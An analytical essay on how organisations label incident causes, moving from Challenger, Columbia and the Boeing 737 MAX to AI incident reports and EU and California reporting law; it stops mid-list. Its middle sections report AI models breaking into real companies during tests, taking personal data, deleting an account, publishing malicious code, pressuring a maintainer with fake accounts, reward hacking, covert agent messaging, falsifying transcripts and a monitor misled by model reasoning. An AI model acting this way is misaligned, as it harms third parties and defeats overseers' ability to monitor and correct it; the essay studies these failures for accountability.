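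The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. People see something happen that the design doesn't allow, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to see it as normal. She developed the idea by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, had made a similar point about the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers took earlier safe flights as proof that damage to the seals was harmless, although the designers had never intended them to erode.

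Labels can speed up this drift because people repeat them without the doubts that first surrounded them. At a review in October 2002, managers saw two slides about the latest foam loss. One stated that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. The other listed several reasons to keep flying, including that foam had not yet caused "Safety of Flight" damage. The first statement only described how NASA had labelled earlier events, but by then managers were using the old label as evidence for the new one.

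### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down until the pilots lost control. The fullest account of how Boeing classified MCAS is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

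Boeing needed MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the function. They began their problem statement with "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and went on to mention manuals and training. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusts the tail. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed.

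The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation experts, thought that if the FAA's engineers had treated MCAS as new, they would probably have asked for an "issue paper", a document that examines an unusual feature in detail. The panel thought this paper would probably have revealed how MCAS could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

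The label also suited Boeing's plans for training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify for the MAX with "Level B" training, which covers minor differences through lectures or a computer course and needs no simulator. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official agreed. The official didn't know that Boeing's managers had approved a redesign of MCAS a few hours before the request. The redesign let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

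In reply to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing said that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about it by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so, and that MCAS is technically part of Speed Trim. The Speed Trim label was therefore technically correct, but it left out the difference that mattered to a pilot, which is that MCAS moves the tail faster than Speed Trim does.

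Boeing also had to choose a hazard class for an MCAS failure, based on how bad the consequences could be. Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in the wider range of conditions the aircraft can operate in, according to a forum's copy of a company presentation, *From Boeing presentation to Congressional Hearing page 16 of 45*. The class above "hazardous" is "catastrophic", which usually means losing the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Because Boeing chose a lower class, it could let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time.

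The choice of hazard class depended on how fast pilots would react. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot dealt with the problem in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether pilots' training and knowledge of MCAS would make them quick enough, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would react too slowly. Boeing kept the lower hazard class. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

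The hazard class and the name conflicted. The engineer's question assumed that pilots might know about MCAS, but Boeing had described the function in a way that would limit training and then removed it from the pilots' manual. Boeing expected pilots to use their existing training for a runaway tail control, which they could do without knowing about MCAS. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, later found that the pilots in the two crashes had not responded as Boeing assumed, and noted that they had faced several alarms at once.

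Engineers raised the right questions about MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether a single failed sensor could make it activate wrongly. In 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated activations, another asked whether this was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. This fairly describes what later happened in both crashes. Two days after the reply, reviewers found "no real requirement violation" and no need for a redesign to deal with faulty sensor readings.

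### Would different labels have changed the outcome?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that if the October 2002 foam strike had been given a more serious label, managers might have responded differently when foam hit Columbia, or might not have launched it at all. The argument is even stronger for the hazard class of MCAS. Each of the two crashes began with one bad sensor, and if Boeing had chosen "catastrophic", it would have needed a design in which one bad sensor couldn't cause a crash. Boeing employees evidently believed that labels mattered, since they held a meeting about one.

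The opposing view is that schedule and cost would have produced the same result under any label. In 2002 NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Columbia's mission wasn't going to the station, but the same managers ran it. Spaceflight Now quotes the board as saying it gave budgets, compromises and changing priorities as much weight as the foam.

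NASA's earlier anomalies support this view. After the 1983 anomaly, NASA installed new tiles but didn't correct the foam. In 1992 it launched a shuttle before closing an anomaly from the previous flight. A 1997 anomaly stayed open through nine more flights while engineers tried to reduce the shedding, and NASA closed it once the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The stricter label led to study of the foam, but it didn't reliably stop a launch or lead to a repair that worked.

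Boeing was under similar pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the committee's five main factors and describes Boeing's race to compete with a new Airbus model. Even a firm objection from the FAA's specialists might not have been enough. In February 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove some lightning protection from the wings of another aircraft, the 787. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

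These explanations are partly compatible, because Boeing chose the name because of cost. But the name also affected people who had no stake in Boeing's costs. An FAA engineer who read that MCAS was an addition to Speed Trim had less reason to examine it closely, whether or not he cared about the race with Airbus. At NASA, many of the managers who chose the label also felt the pressure and decided whether to fly. A different label would probably have changed less there, because those managers could still have closed an anomaly on weak grounds, as NASA had done before.

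Boeing's minutes give cost as a reason for the name, but cost explains the hazard class less clearly. Boeing chose that class using an assumption about pilots' reactions that it had based on FAA guidance, so an honest engineer in no hurry could have made the same mistake. Cost may still have discouraged people from questioning that assumption.

To separate the effect of a label from the effect of pressure, researchers would need to compare similar events that were labelled differently in organisations under the same pressure. Disasters can't provide this comparison, because investigators choose them for their outcomes and seldom study mislabelled events that didn't lead to disaster. Comparing events just above and below a severity cut-off could also mislead, because staff under pressure might rate borderline events as less severe to avoid an investigation.

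Random selection would avoid that problem. A group of hospitals could randomly choose one in ten of the events they normally file without investigation, such as prescriptions that a pharmacist corrects, and give them the full procedure for a serious error, including its deadline. Researchers would check whether the investigators found a cause that the hospital didn't know about, whether the hospital fixed it and whether the same error came back within a year. They would compare the results between overstretched departments and those with time to spare.

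If the selected events led to more repairs in overstretched departments as well as in others, the label would matter even under pressure, and hospitals should change which events they investigate. If overstretched departments completed the investigations but repaired nothing, relabelling would mostly produce paperwork, and hospitals would do better to give someone outside the department the power to insist on a repair.

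## Model, test setup or user: how AI companies have named causes

NASA and Boeing classified their own problems, and the public learned how they had done so only after people had died and investigators had obtained the documents. AI companies are also the first to name the causes of their own incidents, often within days and before anyone outside has seen the logs. A company can decide that its model behaved badly, that somebody set up the system wrongly, or that a user misused it. It can also leave out the worst part of what happened, so that readers infer a milder cause.

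In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a quick account of break-ins by their models and a longer one a few weeks later. Both companies changed how they described the cause, so readers can check their first labels against later evidence.

### Anthropic's account in July

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It described them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

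In each test, a Claude model had to break into an imaginary company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the internet was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the tests. Three models ended up attacking real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the imaginary one.
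- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic reasoned that it had told the models they were offline, that the models' task was to attack something, and that they could reach the internet without breaking out. It also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but conceded that there was no sharp line between the two kinds of failure.

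Anthropic used the label in a list of differences between the incidents and OpenAI's, and a company comparing itself with a competitor has an obvious reason to prefer the milder category. But Anthropic also published evidence against its choice. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself back into thinking that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal and promised more training. A reader of the whole post in July could reasonably have rejected the label.

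### What changed by September

Anthropic changed the label in two steps. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed an operational security failure and two alignment issues. On September 9, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described these alignment issues at length. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when that could cause harm.

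| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment | A configuration error, which exposed misalignment |
| The models' beliefs | Claude "believed" that real systems were part of the exercise | Claude said so, but its reasoning was biased |
| What Opus 4.7 did to the company | Took credentials and reached "several hundred rows of production data" | Downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted a user account |
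| How Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number | Tried to "obtain funds" by several means | Tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency |
| Why the research model stopped | It realised that the target was real | The same, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the moment |
| Number of incidents | Three | Four, including one from January |

The deleted account is the most important addition. The July post doesn't mention that a model deleted or changed any records, and it calls the access to the database the most serious impact identified. Even in September, the deletion appears only in the illustrations, while the main text uses the word "modify" for what the model did to user records. Anthropic doesn't say whose account it was. It may have belonged to a customer, or it may have been a dummy account, since other AI instances seem to have left some in the system.

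"Several hundred rows of production data" is accurate, but few readers would realise that the rows probably described people. During the attack the model counted 433 users and called them real. The July wording shows how a report can leave out harm to people even when its writers are trying to be open.

Some later changes made the incidents look less serious. In September Anthropic thought that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors, who install new packages to inspect them. It also corrected the number of neighbouring systems the research model had got into, from several in its first September text to one.

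Speed explains part of the difference. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found the three incidents the next day and published on July 30. It later wrote that wanting to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. That is a good reason for an early report to be incomplete, but the company could have disclosed the events just as quickly with the cause marked "unknown".

### From what Claude believed to what Claude said

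In the July account, Anthropic repeatedly attributed beliefs to Claude, writing that it "believed" the software library was simulated, "assumed" its targets were part of the exercise and acted under a "false belief". In September Anthropic mostly wrote that Claude "stated" or "claimed" these things, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements.

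This matters because the argument for the July label depended mostly on the belief. If Mythos 5 really believed that nothing was real, the people who misconfigured the test had misled it. If it would have attacked even without that belief, the misconfiguration gave it the opportunity but doesn't explain its willingness.

In one of several tests of this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the computer outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation, and a model has some reason to trust its instructions.

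Replaying the incident with altered evidence is a better test. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. So the doubts it expressed made little difference to what it did.

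The July explanation was still partly right. When Anthropic inserted a line stating flatly that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it had come three turns earlier.

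The belief that everything was simulated can't explain Opus 4.7's attack, which reached the most personal data of any. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the attack to ask questions, the model agreed in 89% of answers that the target company was real, and in 75% it claimed to have permission. When asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had no permission. Further evidence that the company was real did not stop it, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

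In July, Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, because that model was the newest of the three. But in replays from the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but the single good outcome had been weak evidence of better behaviour.

Anthropic also used tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive, and the case for misalignment doesn't depend on it.

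A separate incident is even harder to blame on the test setup alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 in July with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm but considered the incident serious and investigated how alignment failures had contributed.

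### Was it a new kind of misalignment?

Anthropic calls the incidents serious and more severe than anything similar in its earlier reports on its models, but concludes that they were not a new kind of misalignment. In each one, a single copy of a model pursued the task Anthropic had given it. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. It had also seen both faults before. In a business test, for instance, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for price-fixing after describing it as unethical.

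These are fair reasons, but NASA also treated foam strikes as a familiar problem without understanding their causes. Anthropic recognised biased reasoning but couldn't find a single root cause for it, and its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Unlike NASA, it responded by adding tests for the familiar fault, including an exercise that a model can't solve without doing something it isn't allowed to do.

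### The repairs that followed from each label

Most of the repairs Anthropic announced in July concerned the test setup. It said it would secure its tests, monitor them more closely and check the work of outside firms, and it suggested telling models clearly which systems were off limits. It cited blameless postmortem culture and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. These priorities were sensible, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

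The alignment label led Anthropic to examine how it had trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic's staff decided to release the version without those exercises, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy. Alignment tests had shown only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

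So "misalignment" can also be an incomplete explanation. A report that gave only that cause would suggest that the fault lay in the model alone, even though people had chosen which version to release. An investigator who had accepted "operational failure" as the cause would have had little reason to examine that choice.

The investigation also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. One automated monitor reviews transcripts afterwards for reckless behaviour. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The July analysis had made the same mistake of taking the model's explanation at face value.

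### The label in the OECD's records

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry dated September 1, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. Its AI-generated explanation attributes the event to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". The entry mentions organisational changes and a halt in training, which Anthropic had announced in a post the day before. It gives only the operational cause and omits the two alignment issues that the post also named.

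Several other fields are also questionable. The entry lists the harms as economic or property damage and reputational damage, and business as the only group affected. That leaves out the people whose email addresses and chat histories the model downloaded, though the monitor could hardly have known about them, since Anthropic published those details eight days later. The field for the AI system's task was clearly wrong even without the September findings. It reads "Event/anomaly detection", which is what a defender uses AI for, but Anthropic had asked the models to attack. The language model that filled in the field may have chosen that label based only on the word "cybersecurity".

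Unless someone revises the entry, anyone who uses it to count incidents by cause will count these break-ins as a malfunction. The monitor stops adding articles to an event after four days, so the September findings may appear as a separate event or not at all.

News coverage didn't reliably correct the label either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of how the models reached the internet, but it is a poor summary of the assessment, which mostly discusses why they attacked people once they were there.

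### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI (2026) called its case a "security incident" in the title of its first post, on July 21. In the text, it wrote more bluntly that its models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test solutions from Hugging Face, because they were "hyperfocused" on solving a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. Most of its planned repairs were technical controls, and it briefly mentioned the need for better alignment at the end of the list. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* contrasts OpenAI's title with the BBC's headline, which described the AI as going "rogue".

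On August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. It named four patterns:

- cheating to earn a reward, known as reward hacking
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without authorisation
- adopting goals from other agents

The longer account also traced the trouble back to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI meant many of them to work in isolation. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI's security staff opened a security incident, closed a known way of gaining extra privileges and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response did not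 know how significant the messages were, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had built a new message board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The July 4 crash is a good example of how an incident's category can determine what an organisation learns from it. Rebuilding the store is a reasonable response to a security fault. If the late-May observations had reached the same people labelled as, for example, "agents communicating without permission", those people would have had a reason to ask why the agents were doing it before restarting the tests. Axios (2026) headlined its story on the August findings *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders know about these internal failures only because the agents hit another company.

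In its July post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August timeline, the alert that led to this discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

The new label didn't make the test setup irrelevant. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards that it gives customers. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A form that allowed only one cause would have to leave out either the impossible tasks, the missing safeguards or the misalignment. (Describing an event as a test could have legal effects too: *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging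 Face* describes a US bill whose reporting duty would not cover structured testing.)

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach tries to separate what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. These would be useful as separate fields on an incident form, because investigators can usually fill in the first two long before they agree on a cause.

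### What METR found at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the models' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a count of about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

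Their findings complicate OpenAI's explanation of the motive. In its first post, OpenAI said the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly thought the scoring system would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fake a legitimate success. OpenAI's August account partly supports this, since it describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the right answer. This difference matters for the fix, because hiding the answers more securely would not have stopped agents that already had them.

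Wijk and colleagues also found agents researching how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successfully faked steps, all on a small scale. OpenAI's list of four patterns has no separate entry for tampering with records. Incident reports need such an entry because investigators rely on transcripts to find out what happened.

The investigation had its own limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed at most thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues said OpenAI had removed nothing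 important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their findings.

### Naming the user as the cause

Both companies eventually accepted that their models had behaved badly. A company has more reason to resist that conclusion when someone has died and the family is suing.

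Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed. It cited terms of use that barred under-18s from using the product without a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

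The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work. The complaint and the answer are the two sides' positions in a lawsuit, not findings about what caused the death.

"Misuse" is a standard defence in American product cases, and the lawyers who wrote it were making a legal argument, not classifying an incident. As a cause category, it would be badly incomplete, because it records that the user broke a rule but not what he asked, how the chatbot replied or whether the company could have expected such conversations. OpenAI evidently did expect them, since it had trained ChatGPT to direct people in distress towards help. The OECD's reporting form has a single box for misuse and overreliance, so a vulnerable teenager who trusted a chatbot could be counted together with a criminal who used one to commit fraud.

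A fair report could mention that the user broke the terms of use, but it would also need to include the chatbot's replies, what the company knew about the user's age, and what its safeguards did during the conversations. Readers could then judge whether the user's conduct or the product contributed more.

### Leaving out the worst part

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Cruise's first report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, described the collision but not the dragging.

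Someone who read only that report would probably blame the other driver. That driver did cause the first impact, and the Cruise car had little time to react, but Cruise's own system caused the dragging. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Because the report omitted the dragging, it left out both an injury and its cause.

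A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution.

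Cruise and Anthropic both left serious harm out of their first reports. Prosecutors established that Cruise's report was false and meant to influence an investigation, whereas Anthropic volunteered its report, and there is no evidence that it knew in July about the deleted account. A reader with only the first reports can't find the missing harm in either case or tell the two cases apart.

### What independent access would settle

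Regulators could penalise Cruise because there was video of what the car did. The equivalent evidence for an AI model is its transcripts, the test conditions and a working copy of the model, and the developer normally controls all three. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models and safeguards an incident involved, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. It also wants investigators to look for the root cause in training and check whether the planned repairs would fix it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

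At Anthropic, an independent team could repeat the replays and choose its own questions and alterations. If Mythos 5 kept attacking under many different signs that its target was real, the July label would be very hard to defend. Anthropic's September agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, provides access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR's two other publications on Anthropic that autumn don't answer the question:

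- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose that it had.

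With access to training records, outsiders could settle more questions about causes. Anthropic thinks removing the exercises in accepting failure probably made Mythos 5 worse, and OpenAI thinks training may have rewarded its model for probing computer systems. Outsiders could test both explanations by comparing versions of a model trained with and without the suspected cause. They could also investigate whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often notice that they are being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

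Some disputes would remain even with full access. In its June progress report, METR (2026) grades incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its limits, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A report can avoid much of this difficulty by recording what the model did, what evidence it had seen and what it wrote, without saying what it "believed".

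Investigators with access only to the developer could not establish the harm to people, because the developer's transcripts show what a model sent and received but not what happened to anyone afterwards. To find out whose account Opus 4.7 deleted, and whether that person lost anything, investigators would have to ask the company it attacked.

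## Which events the law requires companies to report

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their accounts of the break-ins, so they could choose the timing and wording. A legal duty to report removes some of that freedom, but only for events that meet the legal threshold for reporting. If a company classifies an event as below that threshold, the authorities may never receive a report that somebody could reclassify later.

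Laws requiring companies to report AI incidents are recent. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers together.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit or emergency triage, or built into products such as lifts. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the Commission's AI Office.

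The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, a provider has 2 days from becoming aware of an incident to report an infrastructure disruption, or a serious incident that also harms people's collective interests across several countries. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The infrastructure deadline is presumably shorter than the one for deaths because an infrastructure failure can spread. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for not reporting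 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How the Commission reads the definition

Much of what companies must report depends on words that the Act leaves undefined, including "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". The last example could describe a chatbot that answers in the wrong language or an agent that gains unauthorised access to a bank's systems. This breadth does little harm in a definition, because the event must still lead to one of the four results. But a company that copies the phrase into its report's narrative tells the regulator almost nothing about what happened.

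The Commission also gives an example much like the invented hospital case. In it, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The triage patient's permanent impairment counts as serious harm to health. The hospital would have to tell the software company within 24 hours of identifying the incident, and the company would have 15 days to report it. Three other parts of the guidance could still keep her case, or others like it, out of the AI Act's records.

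One concerns mistakes by users. The Commission limits the duty to cases in which people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If the company decides that the nurse's failure to reassess the patient was such an error, it has no duty to report. That decision would be hard to defend, since nurses corrected 40 similar ratings that month and anybody could have expected them to miss one eventually. But the company decides first, and it may not know about those corrections. The hospital earlier spent money on retraining because the event was labeled "staff error", and here the same label could also mean that the regulator never learns of the event.

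The Commission's draft also reads the duty to report rights breaches narrowly. For death, infrastructure and property, the Act requires the harm to be serious, but it doesn't use that word for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission reasons that the duty only covers serious incidents, so a breach should be reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights "on a large scale". It wants to avoid reports that require no action. Under this reading, a hiring system that rejects all applicants of one ethnicity qualifies, while a wrongful arrest of one person after a false facial match might not. The draft isn't entirely consistent, because it also lists a single person's loan refusal as an example of indirect harm.

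The limit on reporting for medical devices may matter most. If the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches. Triage software will often be a medical device, and the company would then report the patient's injury through the separate system for devices. This avoids duplicate reports, but an official who counts serious incidents under Article 73 will miss most injuries caused by medical AI. An official who searches the device records instead may have trouble telling which ones involve AI, as researchers did in the United States.

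Similar limits apply to operators of power and water systems and to banks that already report under other EU laws. The Commission's example for electricity is an AI system that cuts power mainly to low-income areas. The discrimination is reportable under Article 73, but a blackout that affected rich and poor areas equally would be reported to a different authority under a different law. Unless somebody combines these records, the EU won't have a total count of serious AI incidents.

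### When Article 73 starts to apply

The Commission consulted on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version. Several lists in the draft still end in "[...]", a placeholder for more examples. Its interpretations of user error and rights are therefore the Commission's provisional opinion.

The starting date was originally August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December date for a related duty, which requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on rights.

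Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules that the Omnibus postponed, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. This probably makes no difference, because the duty to report covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. If the invented hospital were in the EU, no one would have a clear duty under Article 73 until December 2027 to report what happened to its patient.

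Article 55 has no such delay. Developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

### The two EU templates

The Commission published a draft template for high-risk systems together with the guidance. Sidhu and colleagues' criticism that the Commission's form concentrates on users when it covers who was affected matters a great deal here, because job applicants, borrowers and patients are mostly people whom a system assesses and seldom use it. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, for example by overwriting log files. OpenAI erased its agents' messages when it rebuilt a package store in July, and a similar rule for general-purpose models might have preserved them.

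The template for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), its fields follow the EU's code of practice. The code divides the information between an early report and later ones. The early report covers:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
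- the chain of events
- the model, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company provides the root cause later, along with an analysis of the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. At that stage it also reports any pattern it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

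This order is good because it makes the company describe the harm before it has settled on an explanation, which would have suited Anthropic in July. The field for victims also doesn't assume they used the model. The weakness is that near misses appear only as background to an incident that has already caused serious harm.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use in training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

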